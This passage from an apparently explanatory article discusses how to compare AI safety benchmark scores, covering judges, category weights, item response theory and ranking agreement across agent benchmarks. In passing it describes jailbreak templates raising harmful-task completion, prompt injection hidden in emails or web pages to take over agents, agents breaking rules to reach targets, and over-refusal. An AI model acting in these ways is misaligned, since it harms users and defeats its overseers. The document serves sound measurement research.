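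Part of such a gap comes from the items, which may be easier or harder to answer safely. The attack method also matters. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites results for AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, in which GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 73% with a jailbreak template. Judges also differ, as Zhang showed with twelve judge prompts.

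Scores from different benchmarks may not be the same kind of quantity. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models in languages or sectors that have no labelled safety benchmark. Its judge grades each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4, and the tool converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. Ten conversations graded 2 give a score of 50, but so do five graded 0 and five graded 4, where half are critical failures. SimpleAudit reports the share of critical failures separately because it can't be worked out from the average alone.

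### Checks before two numbers share a table

The checks below start with the problems that are hardest to repair.

1. Confirm that both scores measure the same behaviour. Refusing a harmful request is different from spotting danger in another agent's transcript. If the behaviours differ, the scores belong in separate tables.
2. Identify exactly what each laboratory tested, including the model version, the system message and any safety filter. A model behind a provider's filter is a different system from the same model without it.
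3. Find the direction, scale and denominator of each score, and convert both to unsafe-response rates if the records allow it.
4. Look up how the two categories relate in the crosswalk. If one category splits into several, relabel its items or calculate bounds.
5. Compare the attacks, including the number of turns and attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time.
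6. Compare the judges and their prompts. If they differ and the outputs still exist, re-score both sets with one judge.
7. Give the categories the same weights in both averages.
8. Calculate the uncertainty of each rate, and check that the benchmark still separates models. If nearly every model scores 0%, a tie between two of them means little.

The website of Reuel and colleagues automatically flags results whose set-ups differ, but only if the differences were recorded.

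When two laboratories use different judges, the gap in scores between two models they both tested is often more informative than either laboratory's rates. A strict judge lowers both models' scores, so much of its strictness cancels out in the gap. Gautam and colleagues found that the effect of the auditor, the language model that plays the user and tries to provoke unsafe behaviour, cancels out less well. When they used GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences in score among all the safety-trained models almost disappeared.

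### The mix of categories

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 2% of violence items and 20% of privacy items. Its overall rate is 5.6% on a suite with 80% violence items and 20% privacy items, and 16.4% on a suite with the opposite mix, even though the model, the judge and the difficulty of the items are the same.

The overall rate is a weighted sum:

R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_k r_k

Here r_c is the unsafe-response rate in category c, w_c is the weight of that category, and the weights add up to 1. An ordinary average weights each category by its share of the items, so decisions about how many items to write also set the weights. An analyst who has the category rates can instead apply the same weights to both suites. With weights of one half each, the model's rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11% on both suites.

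Using the same weights makes the two averages consistent, but it does not show which model is safer. The table adds a second model, which is unsafe on 8% of violence items and 10% of privacy items.

| Weights (violence / privacy) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 50 / 50 | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| 20 / 80 | 16.4% | 9.6% |

The first model looks safer if violence has a weight above 62.5%, and the second looks safer below that. The choice of weights is a value judgement. Equal weights treat the categories as equally important. Weighting by how often users make each kind of request gives an estimate of how often the model will misbehave in use, but it gives almost no weight to rare catastrophes such as help with a bioweapon. Weighting by severity corrects this, but someone has to decide how many privacy violations are as bad as one successful attack. A laboratory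 should therefore choose its weights before it sees the results, and publish the rates for each category so that readers can apply their own weights.

Reweighting can also make a result less precise. If the 80/20 suite has 1,000 items, the privacy rate comes from only 200 of them. Raising its weight from 20% to 50% doubles the standard error of the overall rate from 0.7 to 1.4 points. Reweighting can't help when a suite has no items in a category. HarmBench has no privacy category, for example, so a comparison with a suite that has one should leave privacy out and note the omission.

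Gautam and colleagues compared two models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for a Norwegian public agency, and their results show how the choice of category and measure matters. At the largest size, 27 billion parameters, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher overall and had fewer critical failures. In the language category, it led by only 1.6 points, and its critical failure rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's. An agency concerned mainly with serious language failures might reasonably prefer Gemma, though differences this small could be due to chance.

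### When a category splits

Reweighting requires a rate for each category, and a crosswalk cannot always provide one. Suppose a benchmark reports 12 unsafe outputs out of 100 in one category, and the other system splits those 100 items into a category of 40 and a category of 60. The first category's rate could be anywhere from 0%, if it contains none of the unsafe outputs, to 30% (12 / 40), if it contains all of them. The second category's rate could likewise be anywhere from 0% to 20% (12 / 60).

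The two rates cannot both be at their upper limits, because that would count the same 12 outputs twice. If x of them belong to the first category, the rates are x / 40 and (12 − x) / 60. An analyst who assigns 12% to both categories is assuming, without knowing, that the unsafe outputs are spread evenly.

The lower bound for a category is above zero when there are more unsafe outputs in total than there are outputs in the other category. If 70 of 100 outputs are unsafe and the two categories contain 40 and 60 outputs, at least 10 unsafe outputs must be in the smaller category and at least 30 in the larger one, so their unsafe rates are at least 25% and 50%.

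Bounds are sometimes enough to compare two models. If another model has an unsafe rate of 45% on the 40 items, it did worse than this one, whose rate cannot exceed 30%. If the other model's rate is 15%, the bounds don't show which model did better, and somebody has to relabel items. When the sizes of the two new categories are known, only the items behind the 12 unsafe outputs need new labels. If nine belong to the first category and three to the second, the rates are 22.5% and 5%. When the sizes are unknown, all 100 items need new labels. Both methods require item-level data, so a published total of 12 out of 100 is only enough to calculate the bounds.

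### Item response theory

Neither common weights nor relabelled items show whether one suite is harder than another. A low unsafe-response rate could come from a safe model or from easy items. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, separates the two by estimating a value for every model and every item at the same time. The simplest version has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

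In a safety test, p is the probability that the model responds safely, θ is the model's ability to do so, and b is the item's difficulty. A model with θ = 1 responds safely 73% of the time to an item with b = 0 and 27% of the time to an item with b = 2.

The probability depends only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If analysts fit two suites separately, each scale has its own zero, and an ability of 1 on one may not equal an ability of 1 on the other.

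Models tested on both suites can link the two scales. Suppose model X has an ability of 0.5 on suite A and −0.7 on suite B, while model Y has 1.5 on A and 0.3 on B. Both values are 1.2 lower on B, so the analyst adds 1.2 to every value on B's scale. A third model tested only on B, with an ability of 0.1, would have an ability of 1.3 on A's scale, between X and Y. Items that appear in both suites can also link the scales. Without common models or common items, the analyst cannot determine the size of the shift.

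To show what can be done with the item-level data in their store, Batzner and colleagues fitted this simplest version separately to GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), Wordle Arena (a word game) and JudgeBench (a test of language models as judges).

| Benchmark | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 69 |
| Wordle Arena | 63 | 46 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 55 |

They found that Wordle Arena's items were generally harder and varied more in difficulty. They suggest that GPQA may therefore soon stop distinguishing between the best models, while Wordle Arena will probably still have challenging items. The case study shows that one program can analyse three unrelated benchmarks, none of them a safety benchmark, once their records share a format. But it includes no linking step to put the three on a common scale, so Wordle Arena's items could look harder partly because weaker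 models played it.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits it to benchmarks of harmful compliance, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. It estimates how sharply each item separates safer models from less safe ones (the item's discrimination) and uses the fitted values to detect changes in a model's behaviour.

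Linking works only if both suites measure the same trait. In the example, if model X's results implied a shift of 1.2 and model Y's implied a shift of −0.4, no single shift could connect the scales. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this assumption by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was meant to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. For each pair of benchmarks scored as right or wrong, they held back 20% of the results and predicted them twice, first using one ability per model across both benchmarks and then using a separate ability for each benchmark.

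Prediction quality was measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities for the two benchmarks raised AUC by 0.012 on average when both tested the same general ability, such as reasoning, and by 0.032 when both tested the same safety concept. The improvement was 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks and 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. Linking two refusal suites is therefore easier to defend than putting refusal and over-refusal on one "safety" scale, where a model that refuses everything would do well on the refusal items and badly on the over-refusal items.

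### Do safety benchmarks agree?

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order even if their rates differ. In Zhang's experiment, where only the judge prompt changed, the rankings were much more stable than the rates. The average Kendall's tau between two rankings was 0.89. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 94% of the pairs kept their order. DeepSeek V3 remained the least safe model and MiniMax the safest, while models in the middle sometimes changed places.

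Rankings agree far less when the items also change. Desai and colleagues compared how benchmarks that shared a concept ranked models, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They left out eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks of general ability correlated consistently with others of the same concept. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

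Scoring format explains part of the disagreement. In a statistical analysis of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The effect of sharing a concept disappeared when the researchers grouped the formats into just two categories, judge-scored and all others. An analyst who can choose between benchmarks should therefore prefer comparing two judge-scored ones to comparing a judge-scored one with a multiple-choice one, even if the crosswalk rates both pairs as equally close.

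A benchmark's category can be correct but still misleading, as with the bias benchmark BBQ. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. When models were ranked by BBQ accuracy, the order was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A mapping that puts BBQ under bias describes its topic correctly, but BBQ's accuracy score may mostly reflect reasoning.

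Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations do not prove the benchmarks are bad. A concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, and two benchmarks can each measure a different part well. Either way, someone using a crosswalk cannot substitute one benchmark's score for the other's.

Results seem even less consistent across tests of agents. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to take over the agent. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to reach a target. The table gives the unsafe rates for four of the models.

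| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10, where 0 means no agreement between the rankings and 1 means identical rankings. The two prompt-injection benchmarks share a category, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every test on one and none on the other. However, InjecAgent is of little use for ranking the models because ten of the twelve scored 0% on it.

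The AgentDojo column also needs checking. Li and colleagues calculate the rate of successful attacks as 1 minus a "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the column would be reversed, and the three models listed at 100% would have resisted every attack. The models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, which Li and colleagues cite as evidence that the 100% rates are real, but reversed scores would be just as consistent. Reversing the column would raise W from under 0.2 to about 0.5, based on the rounded figures for the eleven models with complete results. Grok 4.20 would then be the least safe of the eleven on all four benchmarks. Reading a few transcripts would show which direction is right.

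Agent benchmarks other than AgentDojo also rank models differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ranks 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, and the median correlation between benchmarks is only 0.22. Some disagreement is expected because R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in a transcript, while AgentHarm tests whether the model itself behaves unsafely.

The same paper shows that results from a small set of models can be misleading. Across seven models, one R-Judge score and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. Chance can easily produce a correlation like −0.64 with so few models, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of seven models has a standard deviation of about 0.41. The standard deviation is still 0.24 with 18 models.

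Combining several tests into one score can hide what they have in common. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares newly generated adversarial prompts with an aggregate of established safety tests. The correlation was −0.04, and models moved an average of seven places between the two rankings. The aggregate mixes refusal tests with scores from moderation software, which looks for harmful text in a model's output. Some models that behaved safely produced little text for the software to assess and received low moderation scores. *SSP-Bench* recommends reporting refusal and moderation scores separately, which the first check on the list would also require.

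No published study seems to have compared rankings within a single mapped harm category, such as weapons or fraud, across several safety benchmarks. Most of the concepts Desai and colleagues use are broader. Their item-level data are public, so another team could relabel the harmful requests with a crosswalk, score all the responses with one judge and calculate the correlations for each category. The team would also need to compare different categories across benchmarks. If rankings on weapons items in one benchmark matched rankings on fraud items in another as closely as they matched rankings on weapons items, the agreement would reflect general caution rather than anything specific to weapons.

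### The same heading in Norwegian and English

Gautam and colleagues come close to such a comparison in an additional experiment. They tested seven models on four Norwegian and three English scenario packs, which are sets of situations that the auditor acts out with the model. They ran each model through each pack ten times, and one judge scored every conversation, with higher scores meaning safer behavior. Two subjects, safety and health, appear in both languages.

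| Model | Safety, Norwegian | Safety, English | Health, Norwegian | Health, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 24 | 69 | 28 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48 | 83 | 52 | 68 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 69 | 90 | 70 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 68 | 78 | 72 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 7 | 22 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 18 | 39 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51 | 20 | 50 | 32 |

By these figures, the Spearman correlation between the two languages is 0.75 for safety and 0.86 for health, which is higher than in most of the comparisons above. But some pairs of models rank in the opposite order in the two languages, with wide gaps between their scores. Gemma 3 12B scores 16 points higher than Qwen3.5 4B on the Norwegian safety pack but 51 points lower on the English one. A Norwegian agency that chose between them by their English safety scores would pick the model that did worse in Norwegian.

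All four Qwen models score between 10 and 45 points higher on the English safety pack than on the Norwegian one, while the three Gemma models score between 10 and 31 points lower. A difference in difficulty cannot explain this, because a harder pack should lower every model's score. The simplest form of item response theory, which would link the packs by a single shift in difficulty, would therefore fail here even though all seven models were run on both.

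Gautam and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not use them to claim that one family is safer. They treat each combination of pack, grading rules, auditor, judge and settings as a separate measuring instrument whose scores cannot be compared directly with another's. The cause of the reversal is unclear. The packs differ in content as well as language, and the Norwegian ones include questions specific to Norway's law and public services. The judge was a Qwen model and may have scored Qwen models more favourably, perhaps more so in one language than the other. Running the same scenarios in both languages and adding a judge from a third family would help separate these explanations.
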